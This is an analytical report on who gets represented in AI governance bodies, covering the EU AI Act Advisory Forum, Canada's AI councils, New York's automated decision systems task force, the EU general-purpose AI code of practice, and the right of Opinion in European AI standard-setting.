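On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed 174 members from more than 700 applicants. The Commission also aimed for a balance of gender and geography and a suitable mix of expertise, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Forum first met on 19 June, with the Fundamental Rights Agency taking part as a permanent member (FRA, 2026).

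ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counted 36 members from organisations registered as non-profit, but objected that only a fifth of the seats went to groups working for rights and the public interest. These figures cannot show that the Commission broke the balance rule, because academics presumably count as non-commercial too. The count of 36 may also make the Forum look more balanced than it is, since an industry association can register as a non-profit.

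The companies that build the most powerful models are well represented. Lupa.cz's *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI among the members, along with trade associations such as DigitalEurope. The companies know best what a proposed rule would require of their engineers, so leaving them out would make the advice worse. But they have other ways to reach the Commission. ECNL calls the Forum the only formal body with a mandated role for civil society in guiding how the Act is applied, so the nine months between the call and the appointments probably hurt the non-profits more than the companies.

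The Forum's formal powers are modest. Article 67 allows it to issue opinions and other written advice "at the request of" the AI Board or the Commission. The most natural reading is that the Forum has no *own-initiative power*, the right to take up a question without being asked, since the words about a request would otherwise have no purpose. A member could still argue that it has this power, because the same article gives the Forum a general task of advising, lets it set up sub-groups on specific questions, and doesn't forbid unrequested opinions. The annual report is a safer place for an unrequested warning, since the Forum has to write one and the Act requires it to be public.

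Article 67 also contains no *duty to reply*, meaning an obligation on the decision-maker to answer advice, so the Commission may receive an opinion from the Forum and do nothing. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) points out, the Commission must consult the Forum when it prepares a request for technical standards and when it drafts common specifications, which are requirements it can write itself if suitable standards are missing. Even then, it does not have to follow the Forum's advice.

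The article also does not specify who may remove a member. The European Commission describes terms of two years, renewable once. Because the Commission makes the appointments, a member who wants a second term has some reason to avoid displeasing it.

The Forum adopted its rules of procedure only at its second meeting, on 16 November. Members also elected two co-chairs, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe represents the non-commercial side, and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, represents the commercial side. The AI Office presented topics it might want advice on, and members split into groups to discuss either AI agents or AI companions, which are similar to the chatbot in the example.

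ECNL had asked in July how the Forum would vote, and the Commission's report on the meeting did not explain. If adopting an opinion takes a simple majority of the 174 appointed members, the 36 non-profits need 52 allies to reach 88 votes. If a minority may attach its own view, the non-profits can record theirs without allies. Neither the Commission's report nor the summary by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* mentions any formal opinion from the Forum. By the date of the meeting, nearly a quarter of the members' two-year term had passed.

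### Canada's separate councils

Canada has set up separate councils for different interests. The office of AI minister Evan Solomon told BetaKit, a technology news site, that a council on AI and labour would give workers "a direct voice" and serve as a standing channel between labour and the ministry. According to AM800 CKLW's *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'* (2026), its members are largely unions, including Unifor, the Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE), and unions for nurses, teachers and building workers. The council first met on 5 October 2026.

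Union representatives have something close to a mandate. Union members elect their leaders, directly or through delegates, and can find out what those leaders asked for. For example, CUPE (2026) published its account of a federal meeting on labour and AI, where it called for transparency, consultation and strong legal protections for workers. A member who thinks CUPE should have pressed for retraining instead can raise that within the union. Non-union workers have no comparable way to complain.

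The culture council, launched in March, has a looser mix of members. BetaKit reports that its 14 members come from industry, academia, Indigenous governance and civil society, and include people from the games company Ubisoft and from Music Publishers Canada. The government plans to rotate the membership to bring in a wide range of expertise. Rotation also gives each member less time to build a reputation for accuracy, which makes unproven advice believable.

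Prime Minister Mark Carney chose the members of Canada's National Council on Artificial Intelligence, which was announced on 2 October. He will also take an active role in setting their agenda, according to a Canadian Press report carried by AM800 CKLW. *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists 13 members and promises independent advice, while ministers and departments remain accountable for policy. BetaKit's *Federal government launches new national AI council* gives the members' affiliations, none of which is with a union or a consumer group. The members include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield, a venture capitalist, a McKinsey adviser and the head of a pension fund.

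The unions have authority from workers, but they meet the AI minister, on subjects such as skills training and workers' rights. The experts and executives have no such authority, yet they advise the head of government on the whole strategy, including speeding up the adoption of AI, which may affect jobs more than any training scheme will. Meeting separately does have advantages for the unions. They can agree on a position without executives in the room, and no majority of companies can weaken it, as could happen in the EU's Forum. But they lose the chance to answer the executives directly.

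The order in which Canada set up these bodies also favoured industry. In 2025 the government gave a 27-member task force 30 days to draft recommendations for the strategy. The law professor Teresa Scassa complained in Castanet's *Experts says Ottawa's new AI task force is skewed towards industry* that the task force had no experts on labour and employment. The strategy came out in June 2026, four months before the labour council met. Solomon had talked to more than a dozen unions by then, so workers' concerns had reached the ministry. But two members of the task force now sit on Carney's council. ISED's list of Canada's AI advisory bodies includes the task force, which has finished its work, but omits the labour and culture councils.

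### Whether organisations speak for the people they name

The press and a representative can describe the representative's constituency differently. Lupa.cz reported in a headline that Lukáš Benzl would represent Czechia in the EU's Advisory Forum. Benzl, who chairs the Czech Association of Artificial Intelligence, said he would represent the association's members and the Czech AI "ecosystem". Czechia includes translators who have lost work to AI, but they probably have no say in the association.

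Even a narrower claim can cover groups with conflicting interests. Music publishers and songwriters, for example, both want AI companies to pay for the songs used in training, but they may disagree about who should get the money.

The ERGO Network is a harder case for critics of proxy representatives because it is difficult to name a better holder for its seat in the Forum. ERGO Network's *Roma voices enter EU AI governance* describes the network as the only Roma civil society organisation there. Its communications and campaigns manager, Ana Rozanova, holds the seat and promises to bring in the perspectives of the network's members across Europe. Those members can presumably object if she gets something wrong, but a Roma family that belongs to no organisation cannot, and may never learn that the seat exists. The network's mandate is therefore incomplete. But without the network, the Forum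 would have no Roma organisation, and an EU-wide election among Roma people would need a register of who is Roma, which many would have good reason to fear.

### Capture and dependence

Critics also worry that a decision-maker will appoint friends. Western Standard's *Carney names former adviser, Liberal strategist to AI council* gives the example of Thomas Pitfield, who was Carney's principal secretary before Carney appointed him to the Senate. Carney also appointed another member, Patrick Pichette, to run a government agency, and the opposition Conservatives say Pichette gave the maximum donation to Carney's leadership campaign. Given these ties, it is odd to call the council independent without qualification. But the ties do not show what Pitfield or Pichette will advise, and a former aide may be better than a stranger at delivering unwelcome news to a prime minister.

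Crawford and Sobel's model of advice, described earlier, suggests that a group can gain by sending a representative whose views are closer to the decision-maker's than its own are. If the parents differ from the company by 0.2 on the scale used there, and their representative shares their view, the directors' expected loss is 0.061. The parents' expected loss is 0.101, which is higher by 0.2², or 0.04, because the directors still aim for less restriction than the parents want.

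If the parents instead send someone equally well informed who differs from the company by only 0.05, the directors' loss falls to 0.016 and the parents' to 0.056. The directors can believe more of what a moderate tells them, so they make a better decision, which benefits even the strict parents.

This is a reasonable argument for choosing moderates, but it holds only if the moderate knows as much about teenagers as the parents do. It also applies only to the information that advice conveys. If the parents' main power is their ability to generate bad publicity, a representative who mostly agrees with the company will be slow to use it.

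Advisers' dependence on decision-makers for reappointment does more damage than their agreement with them. An adviser who sincerely thinks a feature is fairly safe will say so but will still report a serious problem if they find one, while an adviser who wants another term may keep quiet about it. Decision-makers can reduce this risk by offering a single longer term with no renewal, though they would lose experienced members, or by letting the organisations that nominated the members decide who stays.

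### Who can afford the seat

Seats in the Advisory Forum are unpaid, according to the version of the call circulated by ECTP, a construction research network. This hardly matters to companies, which will readily pay an employee to take part because a seat gives them influence. EcoVadis (2026), which rates suppliers on sustainability, announced for example that its seat gave it a direct voice in turning the regulation into technical design requirements. The civil society groups that signed the April letter said that their funding was constrained and uncertain, and that they needed predictable timelines to have staff available. They also wrote that effective participation often requires established networks and closeness to Brussels, which shuts out many groups that work with the people most affected.

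The signatories have an interest in saying so, and their letter gives no figure for the groups that stayed away. Still, it is hard to see how a care worker on night shifts could give up ten days a year without pay. Paying all 36 non-profit members for those ten days would be cheap, costing €108,000 a year at an assumed €300 a day.

Payment can make representatives dependent on the decision-maker if the decision-maker is free to stop it. The Philadelphia residents in Arnstein's account largely avoided this, since they used public money to hire their own organisers and kept bargaining with the city. A fee fixed for the whole term, whatever the member says, would give representatives on AI governance bodies similar protection. It should cover preparation as well as meetings, because reading long draft guidance takes more time than discussing it.

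### The case for proxies

Defenders of proxy representatives can accept much of this criticism and still prefer them to individuals. People often don't know that an AI system has harmed them. A rejected job applicant sees only their own rejection email, while an organisation that collects three hundred such emails may notice that most went to applicants over fifty. It can then bring evidence that directors can check. It can also keep a specialist on one subject for years, as the European Trade Union Confederation does in the AI standards work covered in a later section.

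Proxies are also usually less exposed to retaliation. A warehouse worker who criticises the employer's scheduling software in front of managers may get worse shifts the following week, a risk that a union official on the union's payroll doesn't face. The difference is greater for someone who depends on the deciding body itself, such as a welfare claimant invited to criticise the agency that pays the benefit.

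Proxies cannot reliably supply the group's own view of what matters. An organisation can mean well, know the law thoroughly and still misjudge what people need, like the Denver planners in Arnstein's account. Before asking for its seat on Canada's council, the machinists' union took the sensible precaution of running focus groups in which members described their daily experience of automation.

The parents' association could go further by asking 45 randomly chosen teenagers about the proposed nightly limit before the directors meet. It would withhold their names from the company and publish their answers next to its own advice. The association would keep the seat and still make the arguments. If the teenagers complained mainly that the chatbot sends them messages at two in the morning, and the association had talked only about total hours, everyone could see that its advice had left out their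 main complaint.

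## Control of the agenda, information and timing

The association can raise the messages sent at two in the morning only if the agenda allows it. If the agenda item is "nightly time limit: approve or reject", the chair can fairly rule notifications out of order. The association may also lack the logs that show how many messages go out at night, or it may be invited only after the engineers have finished the feature. Any of these problems can leave a representative with little to do, even one who has a vote.

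### Who writes the options

Suppose the middle director of the eleven wants a restriction of 0.4 on the earlier scale from 0 (no restriction) to 1 (a complete ban), while the product team wants 0.1. The team puts a single motion to the board, which must either release the feature with a restriction of 0.1 or keep minors off it altogether. The middle director is 0.3 from the motion and 0.6 from the ban, so she votes for the motion. The five directors who want less restriction also vote for it, and it passes.

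Now suppose the association may propose an alternative of 0.4 and the chair must put it to a vote. The middle director and the five who want more restriction all prefer 0.4 to 0.1, so it wins by six votes to five. The association has moved the decision by 0.3 without voting. A vote on the original motion would have helped the association much less. If it wanted 0.5, it would even have voted for 0.1, because a ban is further from 0.5.

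Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published this model of agenda control in 1978 for referendums on public spending. It assumes that only the agenda setter can amend the motion. Directors can usually amend a motion too, but they may not know that a workable alternative exists if the only paper they have came from the product team.

To produce the result in the example, members would need both own-initiative power and the right to have their proposal voted on. They may flood the agenda, but a limit of, say, two items per meeting would prevent this. The EU's AI Act gives scientists a strong form of own-initiative power. A panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model, and the Commission can then classify that model as posing systemic risk. The Act does not explicitly give the Advisory Forum an equivalent power.

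Late advice is less likely to be followed because changes become more expensive as development proceeds. Suppose switching off the night messages would save the company $100,000 in complaints and cancelled accounts. The change would cost $20,000 while the feature is still a design, but $400,000 once the company has built, tested and advertised it. The company would therefore gain money by following the advice at the design stage but lose money by following it later. Most of the developers whom Kallina and colleagues interviewed said that outsiders came in late.

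### New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force

In August 2017 James Vacca, a New York City councillor, proposed that city agencies publish the source code of algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. He had been unable to answer constituents' questions about the systems' results. City officials objected that publication would create security risks and help people game the systems. Under a later draft, the mayor would instead publish a list of the systems, and a task force would study them. By December only the task force remained, according to *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a "shadow report" by critics of the process. The council passed the bill by 47 votes to none.

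Local Law 49 of 2018 gave the task force 18 months to make recommendations on six subjects, including which systems the city should oversee, how people could get an explanation of a decision, how to detect and remedy discrimination, and what to tell the public. The mayor chose the members, who had to include people from charities representing New Yorkers affected by the systems. But the law did not require any agency to show them anything, so the council had removed the disclosure they would need before the mayor had appointed anyone. The law also let the mayor or the chair keep members out of meetings that might involve proprietary information, police operations or public safety, and the city could ignore the recommendations.

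Mayor Bill de Blasio named the task force's members in May 2018. Almost a year later, two of them, the academics Stoyanovich and Barocas, told the city council that the city had not identified a single system to them despite numerous requests (*Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*, 2019). The city had cited privacy and security, and they replied that members could weigh those concerns only if they knew the basic details of real systems. The task force had also begun to design "ADS Cards", a standard form on which developers and operators would describe a system, but the city had it drop them for reasons the two found unclear. The day before the hearing, the city suggested that it might provide two examples. Stoyanovich and Barocas asked the council to give members legal authority to demand information if the city still withheld it.

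The chairs, all city officials, confirmed at the hearing that they did not plan to produce a list. They also had no agreed definition of an automated decision system. The definition in the law arguably covered a spreadsheet that adds up a column, so a complete list might have been enormous, but this was a poor reason for showing members nothing. A week later the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, published a chart of known systems compiled from press reports and other public documents.

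Members eventually saw four systems, from the transport, police, education and fire departments, after the city had worked out a procedure for legal review. According to the official report (New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force, 2019), members collected more than 400 recommendations and kept those they could agree on. They proposed a central office to guide agencies, a public platform for information "where legally permissible" and a process for assessing discrimination. Some members wanted the office to have enforcement powers, and some wanted more detailed reporting by agencies, but the others did not agree to either. The recommendations do not single out any type of system.

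Meredith Whittaker, a former member, told WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force* (2019) that the report "could have been written without a task force convened", implying that the members had no influence. A city spokesperson quoted in MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* saw an "overwhelming consensus" on recommendations the city could act on. On the day the report came out, de Blasio created the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer, which resembles the central office the members had proposed. In Nextgov's *New York Just Set a 'Dangerous Precedent' on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019), Rashida Richardson, the shadow report's editor, dismissed the post as an effort to look active.

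Richardson worked at AI Now, which Whittaker co-founded, so their criticisms are not independent. However, Stoyanovich and Barocas made the same complaint about missing information while the work was under way, and the official report confirms that members disagreed about whether they needed to see real systems.

A week after the report, council member Peter Koo introduced a bill requiring annual reports on the systems agencies use. It became law in 2022 and gave New Yorkers something close to the list that the council had dropped in 2017, but too late for the task force to use it. The public argument over the missing information may have done more to bring about the law than the task force's recommendations did. Also in 2022, the new mayor, Eric Adams, moved the algorithms officer's work into a new technology office. In 2023, state auditors found that the city still had no effective framework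 for governing AI.

### The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI

In New York, most of the conflict was between the city and the outside members. When the EU drafted its code of practice for general-purpose AI (the models behind products such as ChatGPT), outsiders also competed with each other for access. The code sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expected signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty.

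Thirteen experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening online meeting on 30 September 2024, and the experts had received nearly 430 written submissions by the first draft. Participants joined four working groups, which met to discuss each draft. Companies that develop the models also had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the groups. In *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice* (2024), the Commission justified these workshops by saying that the developers were the code's main addressees, and promised all participants high-level minutes.

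Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, interviewed people involved and obtained lobbying papers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), sources said that the promised minutes never reached the other participants. About 350 organisations had no access to the developers' workshops. In the large meetings, these organisations submitted questions beforehand through an app, where others could vote for the questions, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. They could not unmute themselves and could react to the discussion only with emojis.

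Participants also sometimes had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it. The third draft arrived nearly a month late and without warning, which hurt organisations with one or two people following the whole process. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after that draft. According to a participant from the free-speech organisation Article 19, officials told them then that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders quit the process. Others stayed because they feared the code would be weaker without them, although they knew that their presence made the process look more legitimate.

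Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the model developers. They did outnumber the developers, but a thousand people sharing ten questions have less chance to explain their views than a few dozen companies in a workshop.

The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesperson said nobody had received "structural favouring" and all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim seems inconsistent with the Commission's announcement of extra workshops for developers. A better defence is that the developers had to carry out the code and knew which measures were technically possible. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the AI Act did not require the Commission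 to include civil society at all. This defends the developers' workshops but does not explain the missing minutes or the late meeting with civil society.

#### Which safety provisions changed

The most disputed change concerned the list of risks that every signatory must assess. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had five: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation, loss of human oversight and large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft, from March 2025, removed discrimination from the list, and the final code of July 2025 did not put it back. But other changes went in different directions:

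| Provision | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Every signatory must assess it | Optional | Signatories must consider discrimination when listing possible risks, but may conclude that it is not systemic |
| Child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Signatories must consider them | Optional | Signatories must consider them |
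| Publishing safety documents | Encouraged, with redactions | Only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Summaries, on the same condition |
| Assessment by outside experts | Included | Stronger, and required before release | Kept, with exceptions |

The entries on publication and outside assessment in the earlier drafts are based on the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). The digital-rights group welcomed the stronger outside assessment but noted that assessors had to examine only the risks the company had identified, not look for any it had missed. A company could therefore control the agenda of its own assessment through the risks it chose to identify.

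The drafters said that other laws, such as the EU's data protection and platform rules, dealt better with the risks they had made optional. They also read the AI Act as covering only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. The Center for Democracy & Technology replied that those laws leave gaps, because many apply to finished products or very large platforms rather than the underlying models. It also cited research in which larger models processed African American English better but showed more prejudice against it, which suggests that some discrimination grows with capability.

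#### What participants can take credit for

Google and Microsoft had asked, in identical wording, for assessing discrimination risks to become optional, and the third draft made it so. The companies may plausibly have influenced this change, but the drafters might have reached the same result from their narrow reading of the Act, part of which was already in the second draft. We also don't know whether the workshops mattered. The companies sent papers to national governments as well, and Meta said it would not sign without significant changes, then ultimately refused to sign. Because the code would have had little value if the main developers refused to sign it, they could have pressed hard for changes without the workshops.

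The same caution applies to civil society's apparent success. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected to the third draft's weaker treatment of fundamental rights and child protection. The final code again required companies to consider these risks. But eight current and former members of the European Parliament had also protested, and they had helped write the law or could cause political problems for the Commission later.

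Developers did not form a single bloc either. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* criticised the third draft's choice of mandatory risks, although the company was listed for the developers' workshops. Outside assessment stayed in the code, although Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) described discussions about removing it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that industry participation significantly shaped the code. This is probably true of the process as a whole, but it does not show how much influence the separate workshops added.

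Drafters could make such questions easier to answer. The second draft contained boxes explaining some of the main changes since the first. If the boxes had also named the submissions behind each change, and the minutes had been available, outsiders could have compared the changes participants requested with the changes drafters made.

The final code contains little about affected groups' part in later decisions. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) recognises in its preamble the importance of engaging "expert or lay representatives of civil society". Its operative text requires a company to describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outside input influences a decision to go ahead with a model. The chatbot company could satisfy this by writing that outsiders have no such influence. If its model was powerful enough for this part of the code to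 apply, the company would have to consider public mental health when listing possible risks, but it would not have to consult any parents.

### The Council of Europe's closed drafting group

Code participants at least received the drafts and could comment on them before the experts wrote the next one. Negotiators of the first international treaty on AI excluded civil society observers from the drafting. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, had admitted these groups to its Committee on Artificial Intelligence, but in January 2023 the committee handed the text to a drafting group open only to states that might join the treaty. The news site Euractiv reported that the United States, itself an observer state, had asked for this because it did not want to reveal its negotiating positions to non-government participants.

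The reason has some merit, because governments have to compromise to agree on a treaty, and one that has announced a position in front of campaigners may find it embarrassing to give way. The observers kept their places in the full committee and could comment on texts there. But by then the states had already negotiated the wording, and reopening one clause could upset a compromise on others.

The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty in May 2024. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each state may choose to apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures", and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Civil society groups had campaigned against both concessions. They might have failed even if they had been admitted to the negotiations, because several governments wanted a narrow treaty and only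 governments could adopt one. But because they were excluded, they could not hear which governments insisted on the concessions and why, which they could have used to press those governments at home while the text could still be changed.

### When secrecy is justified

If the chatbot company's safety team finds a series of prompts that makes the model give usable instructions for a nerve agent, representatives have good reason to ask how serious the weakness is and when the company will fix it. They do not need the prompts, which would be far more useful to an attacker than to an adviser. The same goes for details of how the company protects its model from theft.

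Trade secrets are a weaker but legitimate ground for withholding information. The Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a commentary from the technology industry, argued that the code had to protect trade secrets and highly sensitive data. A company will be especially careful about what it discloses if its competitors sit on the same body, as they do in the EU's Advisory Forum.

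The risk also grows with the number of readers. If each reader independently has a 1% chance of leaking a document, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with six readers and 83% with 174 (1 − 0.99¹⁷⁴). The 1% is an assumption, but the calculation shows why someone who would trust any individual member of a large forum may still refuse to send it a dangerous document.

These reasons justify withholding particular facts from particular people, but they rarely justify withholding a whole subject, as New York did for most of the time its task force existed. Disclosing the number of messages the chatbot sends to teenagers after midnight would embarrass the company, but the figure would be useless to an attacker and of very little use to a competitor.

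### Sharing sensitive material safely

AI bodies already use some of the available remedies, though seldom for the benefit of affected groups:

| Remedy | Main weakness | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered access: some readers get full documents, others redacted ones | Affected groups may end up in the lowest tier | Under the EU code, the AI Office sees companies' full safety frameworks, and the public gets summaries where necessary |
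| Vetted representatives: a few members read everything and keep it confidential | They cannot tell their group what they read | Neither New York's task force nor the drafters of the EU code used it |
| Summaries of documents or meetings | Whoever writes the summary decides what to leave out | The Commission promised them for the developers' workshops, but participants reportedly did not get them |
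| Independent technical staff who check claims for the members | They cost money and need access themselves | The EU code requires outside evaluators in many cases, but they do not work for affected groups |
| Fixed notice periods | The host may miss its own deadline | The EU code's drafters generally allowed two weeks for written comments |

Vetting is hard to combine with a mandate from the group, because the group cannot judge a representative whose work it never sees. Letting the vetted member publish a verdict without the evidence would partly solve this. The association's representative, for example, could read the full trial data and then state whether the company's public summary is fair. A known critic's endorsement would help the company considerably, so the company would have a reason to write a fair summary.

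Technical staff help most when members would not know what to ask for. New York's task force already had technical expertise, since its members included well-known computer scientists, but they had no right to documents, and staff without that right would have faced the same obstacle. City employees did much of the task force's research and administration, under chairs who were also city officials. Staff who answered to the members would have helped only if the task force also had the legal authority that Stoyanovich and Barocas requested.

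Notice periods are the easiest remedy, but they need a penalty for lateness, most simply moving any item whose papers arrive late to the next meeting. A company would need an exception for emergencies, such as fixing a security hole, and could explain to members afterwards why it had used it. Under this rule, the late third draft would have delayed the discussion by as long as the drafters had delayed the text, and the drafters would have borne the consequences.

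## Written opinions without votes in European AI standard-setting

European technical standards go to a ballot, unlike the EU's code of practice, which its participants never voted on. Four organisations that cannot vote on the standards may attach a written opinion for the voters to read. CEN and CENELEC, the standards bodies that run these ballots, call this the *right of Opinion*. The right applies in JTC 21, their joint committee on AI.

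### Why the wording of a standard matters

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The AI Act treats many systems used in employment as high-risk, so the company has to manage the software's risks, keep logs and let people oversee it. The Act leaves most of the technical detail to standards. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it reviews each standard JTC 21 finishes and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning the law treats it as meeting the matching requirements. A company may use another method but would then have to show that it is good enough, so most will probably prefer the standard.

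The wording of JTC 21's standards may affect job applicants, who will rarely read them. One of the standards deals with bias. The December edition of the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), for which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) acts as secretariat, describes that standard's scope as including "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer". In hiring, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the employer. An applicant over fifty might object to a pattern in the software's rankings that neither of them minds. The scope also refers to the AI Act, which may require more than the two companies would choose, but the description does not mention the people being ranked.

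Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, warned that standards bodies tend to specify a process more than an outcome, so a product can carry the EU's CE mark and still discriminate (Kroet, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*).

### Who votes and who does not

The votes belong to 34 national standards bodies, such as AFNOR in France and Danish Standards. Each gathers views in its own country and takes a national position. CEN and CENELEC concede that the expertise to represent consumers, workers, the environment and small firms is often weak or absent at national level. EU law therefore recognises four European organisations that speak for these interests, and the EU budget helps to pay for them:

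| Organisation | Speaks for | Average EU grant per year, for all standards work | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Follows the work but seldom joins technical discussions |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Active in several working groups and leads a task group on inclusiveness |
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Runs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |

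The four have non-voting observer seats on the committee. In the working groups that write the text, their experts have the same rights as other experts. They can also see working documents and comment on drafts.

All four are proxy representatives, but ETUC comes closer than most to having a mandate because delegates from its member unions steer its standards work. SBS fits that role least well because some small firms sell AI systems and presumably want rules that are cheap to follow.

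Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and the children's rights organisation 5Rights both take part in JTC 21. But they are not among the four listed organisations, so they may not submit an Opinion, even on standards about bias or children's products.

### How an Opinion works

ANEC, ECOS and ETUC have had the right to submit a written Opinion on draft standards since January 2017, and SBS has had it since September 2024. CEN and CENELEC's *Effective participation of Annex III Organizations in Standardization* describes the procedure. A draft normally goes through two ballots, and the four organisations may submit an Opinion at either. At the first, the *Enquiry*, national bodies vote on a draft that the committee can still rework, and the public can comment through those bodies. At the second, the *Formal Vote*, the national bodies decide on the final text.

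Suppose the draft on bias lets the software company choose which groups to test for, and ETUC wants compulsory tests for age discrimination. During the Enquiry, ETUC's staff fill in a form, marking the Opinion "favourable" or "not favourable" and explaining how ETUC took part in the work, and upload it to the voting platform. All the voters and the committee's chair and secretary can read it while the ballot is open. When the ballot closes, the Opinion appears in its own table beside the results. The committee must consider it together with the comments and decide what to do about it. An Opinion cannot amend the draft, so ETUC has to propose its clause on age as an ordinary comment.

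If the committee rejects the clause, ETUC can submit another Opinion at the Formal Vote. The committee must consider it at its first opportunity, usually its next meeting, but the national bodies will have voted by then. The second Opinion can therefore affect the text about to be published only if some national bodies read it during the ballot and vote differently as a result.

Opinions are not counted as votes. Even if all four organisations gave a draft an unfavourable Opinion, they would not affect the result unless they persuaded a national body. CEN and CENELEC defend this as a matter of national delegation. Their argument has some merit, because French consumers, for example, can already take part through AFNOR, and a separate vote for ANEC might count them twice. The argument is weaker in countries where nobody represents consumers. *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU)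 1025/2012* reports that consumer representation remains limited in many national committees.

The four organisations learn what became of their Opinions through a stakeholder group and the Technical Board, which oversees the committees. CEN and CENELEC's central staff send the board an annual Register of Opinions. This arrangement comes close to a duty to reply, but the procedure does not require the committee to give reasons or publish them. Most of an Opinion's readers are therefore the people who took the decision, and an Opinion puts a committee under much less pressure than a public warning would.

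### The trade unions' experience

In January 2026, ETUC presented its view of the right of Opinion to the officers who run CEN and CENELEC's technical bodies. Its slides, in CEN and CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), describe the right as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". An Opinion does little more than highlight ETUC's position, and ETUC makes very limited use of the right.

ETUC may seldom submit Opinions because they achieve little, or it may know less about what they can achieve because it seldom submits them. It also has an interest in asking for stronger rights. But it was speaking to the people who handle Opinions, who could have contradicted it, and it said it was happy with one part of the arrangement, its automatic access to the technical committees, which the international standards body ISO does not give it.

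Staffing is a more basic constraint. ETUC has about 55 people in its secretariat, and the equivalent of 3.6 full-time posts oversee its work on standards. Another 14 to 17 experts sit in technical committees, on subjects from emergency stop buttons and hairdressers' gloves to AI. Before joining a committee, ETUC asks whether the standard directly affects workers, whether it has the expertise, and whether it can afford to stay for several years. Unlike companies, a trade union can't recover these costs by selling products that comply with the standard.

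ETUC can also try to influence the votes through the 34 national bodies, but according to its slides, it does not have an expert for each one. Even if all 17 of its experts did nothing else and took one country each, they would reach only half of the voters.

ECOS's *Public Consultation on the proposal for a revision of Regulation* reports a standards staff equivalent to 16 full-time posts. ECOS spent €2.13 million on standards in 2024, about 71% of it paid by the EU. Despite these resources, it is the least active of the four organisations in JTC 21, presumably because batteries and building materials matter more to its members. ECOS also distinguishes between having access and participating effectively, and says that the current rules still leave important groups underrepresented.

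### Who is in the room

Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that investigated the code of practice, counted the participants in JTC 21 in January 2025. Of the 143 it found, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Microsoft and IBM had four each. Civil society made up 9%, or about 13 people.

The Commission has cited a newer survey, a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent out in March 2025. The Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee's experts. This seems to contradict the campaigners' count, but the difference is smaller than it looks, because everyone outside companies and consultancies came to 45% in that count. A self-employed consultant might fall under "consultancy" in one count and "independent" in the other,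 and people who answer a questionnaire about inclusiveness may not be typical. The Commission's total also does not show how many of these experts came from civil society, which is the figure in dispute.

National bodies cast the votes, so neither count describes them. Corporate Europe Observatory's figures for national committees on AI are more useful here. Kroet reports that 56% of the experts in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands represent corporate interests. An ETUC expert who makes a good argument in a working group in Brussels may never have spoken to the Paris committee that decides how France votes.

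About 200 people registered for JTC 21's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. They came from 22 European countries, with observers from Japan and Canada. ANEC, ETUC and SBS attended, as did Equinet, 5Rights and the non-profit ForHumanity.

#### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Better counts would need information that the standards bodies keep private. The membership list on their platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, make consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests, much as the Commission's rules for its own expert groups require.

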